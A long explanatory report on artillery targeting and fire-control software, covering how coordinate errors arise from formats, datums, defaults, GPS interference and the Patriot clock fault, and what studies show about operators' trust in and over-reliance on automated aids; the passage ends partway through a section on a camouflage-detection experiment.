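# Soldiers' Trust in Targeting and Fire-Control Software: Coordinate Errors, Over-Reliance and Distrust

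## How a target becomes a set of coordinates and a firing order

Artillery fire control turns a report of a target into settings for a gun. Most artillery crews fire at targets they cannot see. The observer who finds the target may be anywhere from a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres from the guns, and the crew works from numbers for the barrel's direction and upward angle and the amount of propellant. For much of the twentieth century, soldiers calculated these numbers with charts, protractors and slide rules. Software now does the calculations, relays the target's position from the observer, proposes a weapon and transmits the order.

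Armies use the word *fires* for attacks by artillery, rockets, missiles and aircraft on distant targets. A *targeting aid* is software that helps a human decision-maker by finding, locating, ranking or identifying targets, or by computing how to hit them. *Fire-control software* is the targeting aid that computes the aim and sends or displays the firing data. Operators have to judge how far to trust these aids, because they can pass a wrong coordinate to the gun if they trust too readily, or lose minutes and discard a better answer than their own if they doubt too much.

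### One fire mission

According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for trainee officers, the forward observer locates the target and requests fire, the fire direction centre calculates the gun settings, and the firing unit applies them.

The first step is to locate the target. An observer on the ground needs their own position and the direction and distance to the target, and working these out by hand gives a coarse result. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, and an error of one mil shifts the result about one metre sideways for every kilometre of distance. According to the Marine handout, a field compass is accurate to within 50 mils either way, so at two kilometres the compass alone can cause a sideways error of 100 m. Distance is usually harder to judge than direction.

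Laser rangefinders and satellite positioning greatly reduce these errors. A drone's software can compute the position of a point in the video from the aircraft's own position, the camera's angle and a model of the terrain. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) describes a US Army exercise in Hawaii in which observers used handheld devices to pull data from ground and air sensors into a shared data platform. At the end of this step, a person sees a symbol on a map and a string of digits. Six-digit coordinates identify a square 100 m across. Ten-digit coordinates identify a single square metre, whether the measurement behind them was accurate to 5 m or to 200 m.

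The software then converts the location to the grid the guns use and adds a height. The grid depends on a *datum*, a model of the Earth's shape and position, so the same coordinates refer to different places on different datums. Height matters because a shell comes down at a slant. If the software places a target 50 m too high, the shell lands about 50 m beyond it when falling at 45 degrees, and further at a flatter angle. *Errors and Mistakes*, a page on the gunnery history website British Artillery in World War 2, describes a 1945 British and Canadian inquiry that found height was a bigger problem than horizontal position. Gunners read the height off the map, and maps of France could misplace a road junction by up to 100 m, so they often read it at the wrong spot. Software that takes heights from a digital terrain model can also read them at the wrong spot, and the operator sees only the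 resulting number.

Next the fire direction centre computes a bearing, an elevation and a propelling charge. Marine Corps Gazette (2024) lists five requirements for accurate fire: accurate target location and size, firing unit location, weapon and ammunition information, weather information, and computation. Software handles the computation, but the other four come from outside it, and it will compute settings from bad data just as it does from good data. The U.S. Army's *Operation of M18 Cannon Gunnery* (1970), the manual for an early gun computer called FADAC, said the computer would give better results than hand calculation if all the data were accurate and correctly entered, and poor results if they were not. It also required checks for obsolete data. FADAC operators could recall their entries to check them. Operators who do not check see the finished settings and little of the data used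 to compute them.

Someone must also clear the mission by confirming that the commander's orders allow the attack and that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. The observer's call is a request, and the centre may change or refuse it. In a large formation, several teams can handle the request before it reaches a gun. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes this process in the US Army's 4th Infantry Division. A strike cell vets the target, mostly by hand. A second cell manages the airspace and chooses the kind of weapon. A third picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and passes the target to the fire direction cell that serves the gun.

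US forces use the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, or AFATDS, for this step. Steve Bohan, a technical lead at its maker Raytheon, described the process in CrossTalk (2004), a defence software journal. The program compares the target with the commander's orders and the available weapons, then shows the operator all the options with a recommendation. The operator can set what the recommendation should favour, such as speed or a type of munition. The person who approves the mission therefore reviews a list, a suggested choice and a map.

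The gun crew receives the settings, points the barrel and fires. In the Hawaii exercise, the data travelled to the guns over a private 5G network, with satellite radio as a backup. The crew sees nothing that shows whether the coordinates were right.

Only someone who watches the shells land can provide that information. In *adjusted fire*, one gun fires single rounds, an observer reports how far off they fall, and the whole unit joins in once they land close enough. According to Matts and Ellis's *Artillery Accuracy* (1990), a study for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, gunners have historically preferred this method because the correction compensates for errors that nobody measured or even knew about in the weather data, the gun's position or the ballistic tables. In *predicted fire*, all the guns fire at once on computed data without this correction, so every unmeasured error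 remains.

Armies have nonetheless moved towards predicted fire. Single ranging rounds give the target time to leave or take cover, and a battery that stays put risks return fire. According to Breaking Defense, US officers concluded from the war in Ukraine that a unit has seven or eight minutes to move. Guided shells and bombs take the trend further because they steer themselves to the coordinates. *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called for sensors whose location error is about as small as the guidance error of precision weapons. Landing a shell within 5 m of its coordinates helps little if the coordinates are 100 m out.

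### The software by name

AFATDS entered service in the mid-1990s. In *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, a Raytheon manager calls it a "rules-based expert system", meaning that it applies rules people wrote in advance. Operators at every level from platoon to corps use it through a map and menus.

The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), the intended successor to AFATDS, runs on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application owned by the US government. *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) reports that the Army aims to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or fewer. DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* reports plans for three versions: one for fire support, one for tactical fire direction (broadly, which unit fires and with what) and one for technical fire direction (the gun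 settings). Two divisions tried the suite in exercises in 2025 and 2026, but AFATDS remains in use. *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, December 2025) reports a $15.4 million Army contract for further upgrades to it.

US commands use the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, mainly before a fire mission begins, to combine intelligence and prepare targets.

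Ukraine's best-known programs came from outside the big defence contractors. Kropyva ("nettle") is tablet software from the volunteer charity Army SOS that units use to share enemy positions and compute firing data. United24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software*, an admiring article from a fundraising outlet, reports nearly 200,000 installations. GIS Arta grew out of a ballistic calculator that an artillery officer wrote in his spare time. It gathers targets from drones, observers' phones, radars and satellite images, and matches them to guns within range. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) reports that it can take as little as 30 to 45 seconds from finding a target to assigning the mission.

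### Location error, scatter and bias

*Target location error* is the distance between the coordinates given for a target and its true position. The shells may also land some distance from those coordinates, which adds a second error. Both errors used to be large. *British Artillery in World War 2* reports that the British and Canadian inquiry began because perhaps as few as 7% of predicted engagements had been accurate enough. In some trials, observers with good maps had a "probable error" of more than 100 yards, meaning that at least half of their locations were off by more than 100 yards.

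How much an error matters depends on how it behaves from one shot to the next. *Random scatter* differs with every round because of small variations in, for example, the amount of propellant or the lay of the barrel. *Bias* moves every shot the same way. *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles* (Strohm, 2013) describes an intermediate type, *variable bias*, which stays constant through one engagement and changes by the next. The paper covers small arms, where a misjudged wind or range causes variable bias, but the statistics also apply to howitzers, where an old weather report has much the same effect.

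Take two independent errors along the line of fire, one of 30 m and one of 40 m. These figures are standard deviations, so about two thirds of results lie within that distance of the average. The two errors sometimes push the same way and sometimes cancel, so the total is smaller than 70 m. The rule is to square them, add the squares and take the root:

√(30² + 40²) = √(900 + 1,600) = √2,500 = 50 m

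Matts and Ellis ran this calculation backwards on real data. A 155 mm howitzer, firing at 13 to 14 km after a correction from one round tracked by radar, had a total range error of about 50 m. Round-to-round scatter accounted for 30 m, leaving 40 m as the error in the centre of the pattern. Firing more rounds on that occasion would average out the scatter but would not reduce the 40 m error.

Suppose that someone enters the target 300 m from its true position, and that the shells scatter independently with a standard deviation of 50 m. The average point of impact of *n* rounds then has a standard deviation of 50/√*n* metres, which is 25 m for four rounds, 10 m for 25 and 5 m for 100. Firing more rounds therefore brings the average closer to the wrong point. The target is six standard deviations from the centre of the pattern, so practically no shells land there, and they hit whatever is at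 the wrong coordinates instead. Guns with less scatter do not help, because in Strohm's account a tight group far from the bullseye virtually rules out hitting it, while a loose group centred on it will hit now and then.

The people firing can also notice scatter, since an observer who sees shells landing far apart knows that something is loose. A bias in the coordinates produces a tight group of impacts, consistent settings on every gun and no warning on the screen, so only someone who knows the target's true location can see it.

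### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an operator's belief that an aid will do its job in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is whether the operator acts on the aid's output. Operators often have one without the other. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) describes AFATDS users who had grown accustomed to working around its problems, and a division commander who called troubleshooting a normal part of operating it. Those soldiers relied on the system every day without much faith in it. A crew can also trust a program but be unable to use it because the radio link is down.

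*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the aid is in the current conditions. A program may place targets to within a few metres while satellite signals are clean and do far worse when an enemy jams them. An operator with calibrated trust relies on it less during jamming, even though the screen looks the same.

*Automation bias* means following an aid's output, or missing what it fails to report, instead of weighing other evidence. A fire direction officer shows the first form by passing on a grid reference that lies in a village when the observer has described trucks in an open field. The officer shows the second form by assuming that no friendly troops are near the target because the map shows none, when a patrol has not sent its position.

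*Disuse* is ignoring or abandoning an aid that would have improved the result. A crew that switches off a faulty program has made a sound decision, but it can be hard for an observer to tell this from disuse at the time. Automation bias is also hard to identify, because following the software is usually right and nobody investigates the missions where that was the right choice.

A gun crew usually cannot see the target, and the fire direction centre normally cannot either, so they cannot spot a software error by looking. If software can assign a mission in 45 seconds and the guns must be gone within eight minutes, few crews have time to redo the calculation by hand. A second calculation would catch an arithmetical slip or a mistyped charge, but not a wrong grid reference, because it starts from the same grid reference. Only an *independent check*, one that uses different data or a different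 method, can expose that kind of error. Examples are a second sensor or the observer's own description of the place.

Brigadier General Shane Taylor, whose office buys the Army's new command networks, told Bailey that AI will remain a decision aid and that commanders "will make the final judgement calls". In a fire mission, they make that call from a map symbol, a short description and a recommended weapon. How much their judgement adds depends on what other information they have to check the screen against.

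## How software faults and wrong settings shift coordinates

Small faults can move a coordinate by hundreds of metres. For example, a receiver can reset after a battery change, someone can leave a height field empty, two services can write the same position in different formats, or a clock can run too long without a restart. The gun, bomb or radar may then work as designed but still point at the wrong place.

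### A battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 bomber supporting special forces in southern Afghanistan dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a command post that the Americans shared with Afghan allies. The crew meant to hit a Taliban position, but an Air Force combat controller, a specialist who directs air strikes from the ground, had given them the coordinates of his own position.

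Cole (2002), in *Air Weapons*, described how this happened. The controller carried a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver (PLGR), a handheld set he also used to calculate target locations. A few minutes earlier, he had calculated the target's location in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted. The battery was low, so he replaced it. He did not know that a PLGR calculates its own position when it comes on, and he read the new coordinates to the B-52 crew as the target's.

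The two sets of numbers probably looked much alike. One hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km, so positions a kilometre or so apart usually share the same whole degrees and often the same first decimal. The change of format also made the error harder to notice, because the digits he had given the Navy pilots would not have matched the Air Force version even without an error.

Three Americans died. Harel's *Combat fire support* gives the number of Afghans killed as five, while other accounts give ten, with about 40 people wounded.

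Pentagon officials blamed a lack of training, and Cole adds that the troops had only recently received the equipment. Harel, who analyses accidents in terms of how people and machines interact, blames the design. On his account, the PLGR had separate modes for navigation and for acquiring targets. The battery change put it into navigation mode in the middle of a strike, and nothing else in the system compared the receiver's mode with the task under way. The receiver had also prompted the controller to change the battery. Harel objects that the training explanation treats the battery change as bad luck, when batteries always run down and a designer can plan for it: "if the design enables the operators to fail, eventually they will."

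Harel's case rests on the published account of the accident, but an article in Field Artillery (2003), the US Army's professional bulletin for gunners, supports part of it. Xavier Herrera, a Marine survey officer who taught at the Army's artillery school, wrote there that the PLGR's designers had intended it as a navigational aid and that it was not suitable for precise targeting. A receiver that starts up with its own position is useful for navigation, but the same default is dangerous when the user is about to read out a target's coordinates. A controller who knew about the reset would probably have caught the error, so the Pentagon had a point about training. But that defence depends on the controller remembering the reset while an aircraft waits.

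### Missing heights and default values

A fire-control program needs a height for the target. If the operator leaves the field empty, the program can stop and prompt for a number, or it can fill in a default. Zero is a risky default because it is also a real height, sea level. Once the program has stored a zero, its later calculations treat a target whose height nobody entered as a target at sea level.

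Suppose that a target stands 200 m above sea level and the program uses zero. The program computes a path that passes through the right map position, but 200 m below the real ground. The shell therefore strikes the ground before it gets there. If it falls at 30 degrees to the horizontal, it travels 200 / tan 30° = 346 m forward during the last 200 m of its fall, so it lands about 346 m short. The angle of fall changes the result a great deal:

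| Angle of fall | Distance short for a 200 m height error |
|---|---|
| 15° | 746 m |
| 30° | 346 m |
| 45° | 200 m |
| 60° | 115 m |

This calculation assumes level ground around the target and a straight path over the last part of the flight. Sloping ground would change the figures, but the shell would still land short.

A fault of this kind may have killed two soldiers at Fort Drum, a US Army post in New York State. On 20 March 2002, two high-explosive shells landed near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. Associated Press (2002) reported that the crew had fired the 105 mm shells from about three miles away, and that the soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area. One soldier was first reported dead and 14 injured, and one of the injured died that night. According to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*,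 the shells fell about a mile and a half short of their target. Police1 reported that the Army sent an investigation team from Fort Rucker, Alabama. A Defense Department spokeswoman expected a report in six to nine months.

The link to software comes from one line in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015), a catalogue of computer failures. It attributes the deaths of soldiers in a training incident to a software problem in AFATDS, the US fire-support system, in which "unspecified altitude defaults to zero". Neumann classifies the case as both a design flaw and a confusion between operator and machine. The entry refers to a journal issue of November 2002, eight months after the accident, so the timing fits Fort Drum. But it names no place, and Neumann warns that some incidents in the catalogue need further study. The Army's own finding on the cause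 remains unconfirmed, so the connection between the default and these two deaths is also unconfirmed.

The reported distances also cast doubt on whether a height of zero explains the miss. Fort Drum lies roughly 200 m above sea level, and a 200 m height error would make a shell fall a mile and a half (about 2.4 km) short only if the shell came down at about five degrees. A howitzer shell fired over several miles normally falls more steeply. If a height of zero did play a part, another error probably added to it, or the early press figure was wrong.

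Even a height that someone has entered may come from a poor source. Kravets, Polets and Paschetnyk (2024), in *Точність картографічного забезпечення (координатної прив’язки) у програмно-апаратному комплексі “МАПА”*, a study from Ukraine's army academy, tested the map software MAPA against a catalogue of surveyed points and against navigation equipment. They found deviations in coordinates that users read off the map image, and also examined the software's heights. They recommended that the software account for ground heights and advised junior commanders on when to use navigation equipment instead of the map image.

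### One position in several formats

People write latitude and longitude in at least three ways. A degree contains 60 minutes and a minute contains 60 seconds, so the same latitude can appear as 34°12'30", 34°12.50' or 34.2083°. In 2003, according to Herrera's article, the US Navy used degrees, minutes and seconds, the Air Force used decimal degrees, and the Army and Marine Corps used a grid in metres. Herrera complained that too many artillerymen could not plot latitude and longitude on their maps, or did not know their receivers well enough to convert a position for a pilot who asked. The PLGR could convert a position if the user stored it as a waypoint and changed the display format in a menu.

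The latitude 34°12.50' means 34 degrees, 12 minutes and 30 seconds, because the digits after the point are hundredths of a minute. Someone who reads them as seconds gets 34°12'50", which is 20 seconds too far north. One second of latitude is about 30.9 m on the ground, so the point moves by 617 m. The same mistake in longitude would move it by about 512 m at this latitude, because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles.

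The size of the error depends on the digits, because each hundredth of a minute is worth 0.6 of a second and reading it as a whole second adds 0.4 of a second. A position ending in .05' would move by about 60 m, and one ending in .59' by nearly 730 m. From .60' upwards, the misreading gives 60 seconds or more, which is not a valid value, so software that checks for impossible values can reject the entry. About six in ten of these misreadings would still pass such a check because they give a valid position.

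Other confusions produce larger errors, which are easier to catch. If a clerk types the latitude 34°12'50" as 34.1250 and the software treats this as decimal degrees, the point moves almost 10 km south. An officer who glances at the map has a good chance of noticing.

The controller in Afghanistan converted the target's coordinates from the Navy's format to the Air Force's shortly before he changed the battery. Cole does not attribute the bombing to this conversion, but it shows that in a joint operation one person may have to produce the same position twice within minutes, and could make a mistake each time.

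### Coordinates on different datums

Two people can use the same coordinate format, copy every digit correctly and still mean different places if their maps use different datums, or models of the Earth. Surveyors designed many older datums to fit one country or region, so a datum that fits Iraq may be offset by hundreds of metres from one that fits the whole globe. Herrera counted more than 1,000 datums still in use.

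The 1991 Gulf War made American gunners pay attention to mismatched map settings. According to *Field Artillery*, some rounds missed their targets by up to 750 m because the forces were using maps with different datums, Earth models and grid zones. In one case, an airborne observer sent an enemy unit's position to an artillery headquarters, which passed it to a Navy ship. The ship fired two salvos, and the observer reported that they had missed by 527 m. The observer and the headquarters were using Nahrwan, a local datum, while the ship was using WGS84, the worldwide datum used for satellite positioning.

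Nobody in that chain had mistyped a number. The Army's artillery school investigated that year and found that its systems converted poorly between datums and that gunners did not understand datums. It also concluded that every position should be labeled with its datum.

The problem persisted with satellite receivers. A GPS receiver computes its position on WGS84 and then converts it to the datum the user has selected, so one wrong menu setting shifts every position it shows. Herrera also warned that a paper map and a digital map of the same area might use different datums. Soldiers may find that a point's coordinates differ by several hundred metres between the two maps, or they may never compare them.

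In Ukraine, many military maps still use the old datum, SK-42, which Soviet surveyors introduced in 1942. Satellite receivers and Western weapons use WGS84, so soldiers have to handle both. By the standard conversion formulas, the same latitude and longitude in the two datums mark points roughly 100 to 150 m apart in Ukraine, mostly east–west, which is enough to put a precision shell in the wrong trench.

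Confusing the metric grids can also cause errors. The Soviet grid keeps true scale along the centre line of each map zone, while the grid that NATO forces use shrinks distances there by 0.04%. Both grids give a place's "northing" in metres from the equator, so at 49 degrees north, about 5,430 km from the equator, the two northings for the same place differ by about 2.2 km. Software can easily convert between them if someone has specified which grid the number came from.

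### A common grid for observer, radar and gun

Gunners call the solution to these mismatches a *common grid*. Herrera defines it as a datum with its Earth model, a coordinate system, a map projection, and a shared survey that ties everyone's position and direction to the same reference points. Three of the five requirements for accurate predicted fire depend on the common grid: the target's location, the gun's location and the weather data.

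The shared survey matters because many errors cancel when everyone shares them. Suppose a radar and a howitzer both take their positions from a survey marker that is recorded 50 m too far east. The radar measures the distance and direction to an enemy mortar, so it also places the mortar 50 m too far east. Because the howitzer's recorded position is off by the same amount, the calculated distance and direction from gun to mortar are right, and the shell hits. If surveyors correct the radar's position but not the howitzer's, the shell will miss by 50 m, although the data are more accurate than before.

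Targets from outside the local group do not benefit from this cancellation. A satellite image or a distant drone may supply coordinates that are correct on the worldwide datum, and the gun's own 50 m error then adds in full to the miss. An army that draws targets from more sensors has more points where it combines positions obtained in different ways.

Errors in direction also shift coordinates. Each mil of error moves a target's plotted position by about one metre per kilometre of range, so a radar with its reference direction two mils out would misplace a mortar 15 km away by about 30 m. Under the rules in Herrera's article, a unit had to convert its survey data to those of the higher headquarters if the two differed by two mils in direction, 10 m in position or 2 m in height. Aircraft sensors can also be misaligned, as they were on the gunship that attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,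 in 2015.

The fire direction centre also corrects for wind, which a weather section measures relative to its own north reference. If that reference is wrong, the correction shifts the shell partly in the wrong direction. NATO's standard was looser for weather equipment than for guns. It required half of the weather equipment's position errors to fall within 114 m and half of its direction errors within 9 mils, compared with 17.5 m and 0.4 mils for a towed howitzer.

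Herrera worried that satellite positioning had made units careless about verification. Gunners compared the PLGR's stated accuracy of 10 m with the howitzer's 17.5 m and concluded that they could skip the check. But the 10 m figure is a *circular error probable*, the radius within which half of the readings fall. If the errors follow the usual bell curve in each direction, one reading in sixteen is more than 20 m out. The receiver also could not supply a direction accurate enough for any artillery system. Herrera quotes an observer at an Army training centre who wrote that "all too often" units there did not make the second check on their positions.

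### Jammed and false satellite signals

A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio signals travel about 300 m in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of that size in one signal makes the receiver misjudge its distance from that satellite by about 300 m. The computed position then shifts by an amount that depends on where the satellites are in the sky.

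*Jamming* drowns out the signals with radio noise. *Spoofing* sends imitation signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. In 2003, Field Artillery also listed *masking* by buildings or heavy tree cover, disturbances from solar flares, and accidental jamming by friendly forces. At the time, the Army expected new security modules to make receivers less vulnerable, though not immune. Twenty years later, jamming was routine for soldiers in Ukraine.

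These causes can delay a position, distort it or remove it. Losing the position is often the least dangerous of the three, because a receiver that shows no position forces the crew to use another method. A distorted position gives them no such reason to change. Guns and radars with inertial navigation, which tracks movement from a starting point, can continue without satellites for a time, although small errors build up until the crew updates the system at a surveyed marker.

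The direction of the miss depends on whose receiver is wrong. If a false signal places an observer 300 m too far east, the reported target position also shifts 300 m east, and the shells land there. If it places the gun 300 m too far east, the computer adjusts the shot to suit the false position, and the shells land 300 m west of the target. If both receivers shift by the same amount, the errors cancel, as they do with the faulty survey marker. A battery cannot count on the errors cancelling, because a jammer or spoofer rarely affects every receiver in a dispersed force equally.

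A crew that moves in and out of jammed areas also cannot learn one fixed correction. An old map is wrong by the same amount every day, so gunners can measure the error and correct for it. Interference may change with the distance to the jammer, the terrain and the time of day, so a successful mission yesterday is poor evidence that today's position is accurate.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Timing errors can also become position errors inside a computer. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the software converted time.

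The Patriot's radar first searched a wide part of the sky. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the *range gate*. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system did not track the missile and so could not engage it.

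The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second, then converted the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal notation, so the computer cut it off to fit its 24-bit registers. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the accumulated error was 0.3433 seconds.

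The prediction used the interval between two times, so the same error in both would have cancelled almost completely. But according to Neumann's catalogue, the software used 24-bit and 48-bit versions of a tenth interchangeably. When it converted one time with the more precise version and the other with the less precise one, the interval contained the whole accumulated error.

GAO calculated how far the gate moved:

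| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 m per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 m per second, which would make the final shift about 575 m. Patriot officials said that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and at either speed the shift was far beyond that limit.

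The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks earlier. US commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. American officials thought the Israeli case unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for so long. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working. The calculation was simple because the shift was proportional to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20 hours.

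On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detail. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. Wartime transport delayed the corrected software, which reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

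The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. Neumann's catalogue, drawing on a 1991 press account, gives a specification of 14 hours of continuous operation. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Ding (2024), who cites the GAO investigation, does not deny that human error played a part in such failures, but argues that the way developers built the systems "set end-users up to fail". The crew at Dhahran had a warning that did not specify how many hours of operation were too long, and their equipment did not show how far the range gate had moved.

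### Why the output looks normal

Software can test whether a coordinate has the right number of digits, has seconds below 60 and lies within range. These tests catch malformed or out-of-range entries but can miss plausible errors. After the battery change, the PLGR in Afghanistan displayed a real position, in the right format and probably accurate to within metres. The ship in the Gulf received the observer's digits exactly as sent. A height of zero is valid on any coast. Even a correct coordinate from an outdated target record passes all these tests.

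Many of these faults are harder to notice because they move a point by only 300 to 700 m. On a small-scale map, that may put the point in the next field or on the other side of the same village, so a fire direction officer has little reason to question it. But the shift is many times the distance at which a howitzer shell is likely to damage its target. A ten-kilometre error is easier to notice, which gives someone a better chance to stop the mission.

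*Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a newsgroup message summarising an Aviation Week article, reported that the system at Dhahran had neither recognised the Scud as a target it could engage nor displayed it, even though the crew had received word of the missile by voice and data. The article attributed this to the Scud's unusual speed, an explanation since replaced by GAO's analysis of the clock. A misplaced range gate would also produce a missing symbol. Operators who see nothing on the screen have to decide whether the sky is empty, as it usually is, or the software is searching the wrong part of it.

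The observer in the Gulf could report a 527 m miss because he was watching the shells land, and the ship had fired only two salvos by then. The B-52 crew dropped a single bomb from high altitude. Only the controller knew both where the Taliban were and what he had read out over the radio, and his handheld receiver showed a position that looked like the one he had asked for.

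## How operators gain and lose trust in an aid

An operator who cannot see that a coordinate is wrong has to judge the software on other evidence. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, sorts this evidence into three kinds. *Performance* is how well the aid has done its job so far. *Process* is how the aid works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for.

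The satellite receiver used in the 2001 bombing in Afghanistan had a good performance record. A user who looked only at that record would have missed two reasons not to trust the receiver with targets, which were that it reset at start-up (process) and that it was designed for navigation (purpose).

Lee and See list workload, time pressure and the effort of setting up an aid, along with trust, as influences on whether people use it. Trust can also match an aid badly without being too high or too low overall. It can respond too little to changes in accuracy, as when an aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and the operator's trust barely changes. It can also extend to the whole system when only one function deserves it. A gunner may have watched a program calculate elevations correctly for years, but that record is not evidence about the accuracy of the grid references that other people send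 in.

New users have no experience with an aid, so their first impressions come from instructors, colleagues and demonstrations. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this delay. In another experiment, reported in *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020), people checked 25 images that a simulated classifier had labelled. Those who saw only images with high confidence scores changed fewer labels and trusted the classifier more afterwards. A demonstration on clear, easy targets could have the same effect on a gun crew.

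### Trust against self-confidence

The best-known experiments on when people hand a task to a machine used a simulated orange juice plant. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run two pumps and a heater, setting each to automatic or manual control. In the experiment they published in 1992, participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply after each fault and took time to recover.

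Their 1994 study added self-confidence and produced what became a standard rule, that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves and otherwise take manual control. A later driving study is consistent with this rule. Errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

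The rule explains which mode people settle into better than it explains when they switch. Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed a setting during a session, even after a failure, according to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001).

A recent test supports the part of the rule about trust in the aid more firmly than the part about self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people 30 trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, the participant either accepted a scripted AI answer or acted independently. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of that choice. Self-confidence had less influence, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it had any effect after accounting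 for those beliefs.

### One success or failure at a time

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much a single result changes trust. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then took a 40-trial memory test. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

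| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. Earlier experiments, including Lee and Moray's, had found the same imbalance, but with only one or two failures each. In this experiment, it held even when the aid failed 12 times out of 40.

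It can be rational for a failure to lower trust more than a success raises it. Suppose an operator judges an aid by ten past results, eight of them right, for a score of 80%. One more success raises the score to 9 out of 11, or 82%, while one failure lowers it to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The failure moves the score four times as far because it is more surprising. For an aid that people expect to be right about three times in four, the ratio would be three to one.

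Other changes in trust are harder to justify. When the aid gave wrong advice to people who had first answered correctly, they lost less trust if they ignored it (−3.7) than if they followed it (−5.0), although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*. In a fire direction centre, a wrong grid reference caught in time would damage the crew's trust less than one that nobody catches, even though the aid's next error may get through.

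After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. People had ranked the aids correctly within about ten minutes, helped by feedback after every trial.

Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as the number. Lee and See report a consistent finding that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large, constant one, because people can learn to work around a constant fault, as gunners do with an old map's known offset. People also trust an aid less than its later record warrants if it was unreliable at first, partly because those who have stopped using it don't see that it has improved.

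### Spotting camouflaged soldiers

Mary Dzindolet's group studied trust with a task closer to targeting. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, the US Army's artillery post in Oklahoma. Each photograph appeared for three quarters of a second, and about half contained one soldier in some degree of camouflage. The researchers also gave the students an aid, described as a program that looked for contrasts suggesting a human. It displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

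In one experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before they gave their own. The aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. At all three levels, students made more errors when the aid was wrong (27%) than when it was right (13%). Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that over-reliance was a bigger problem than disuse.

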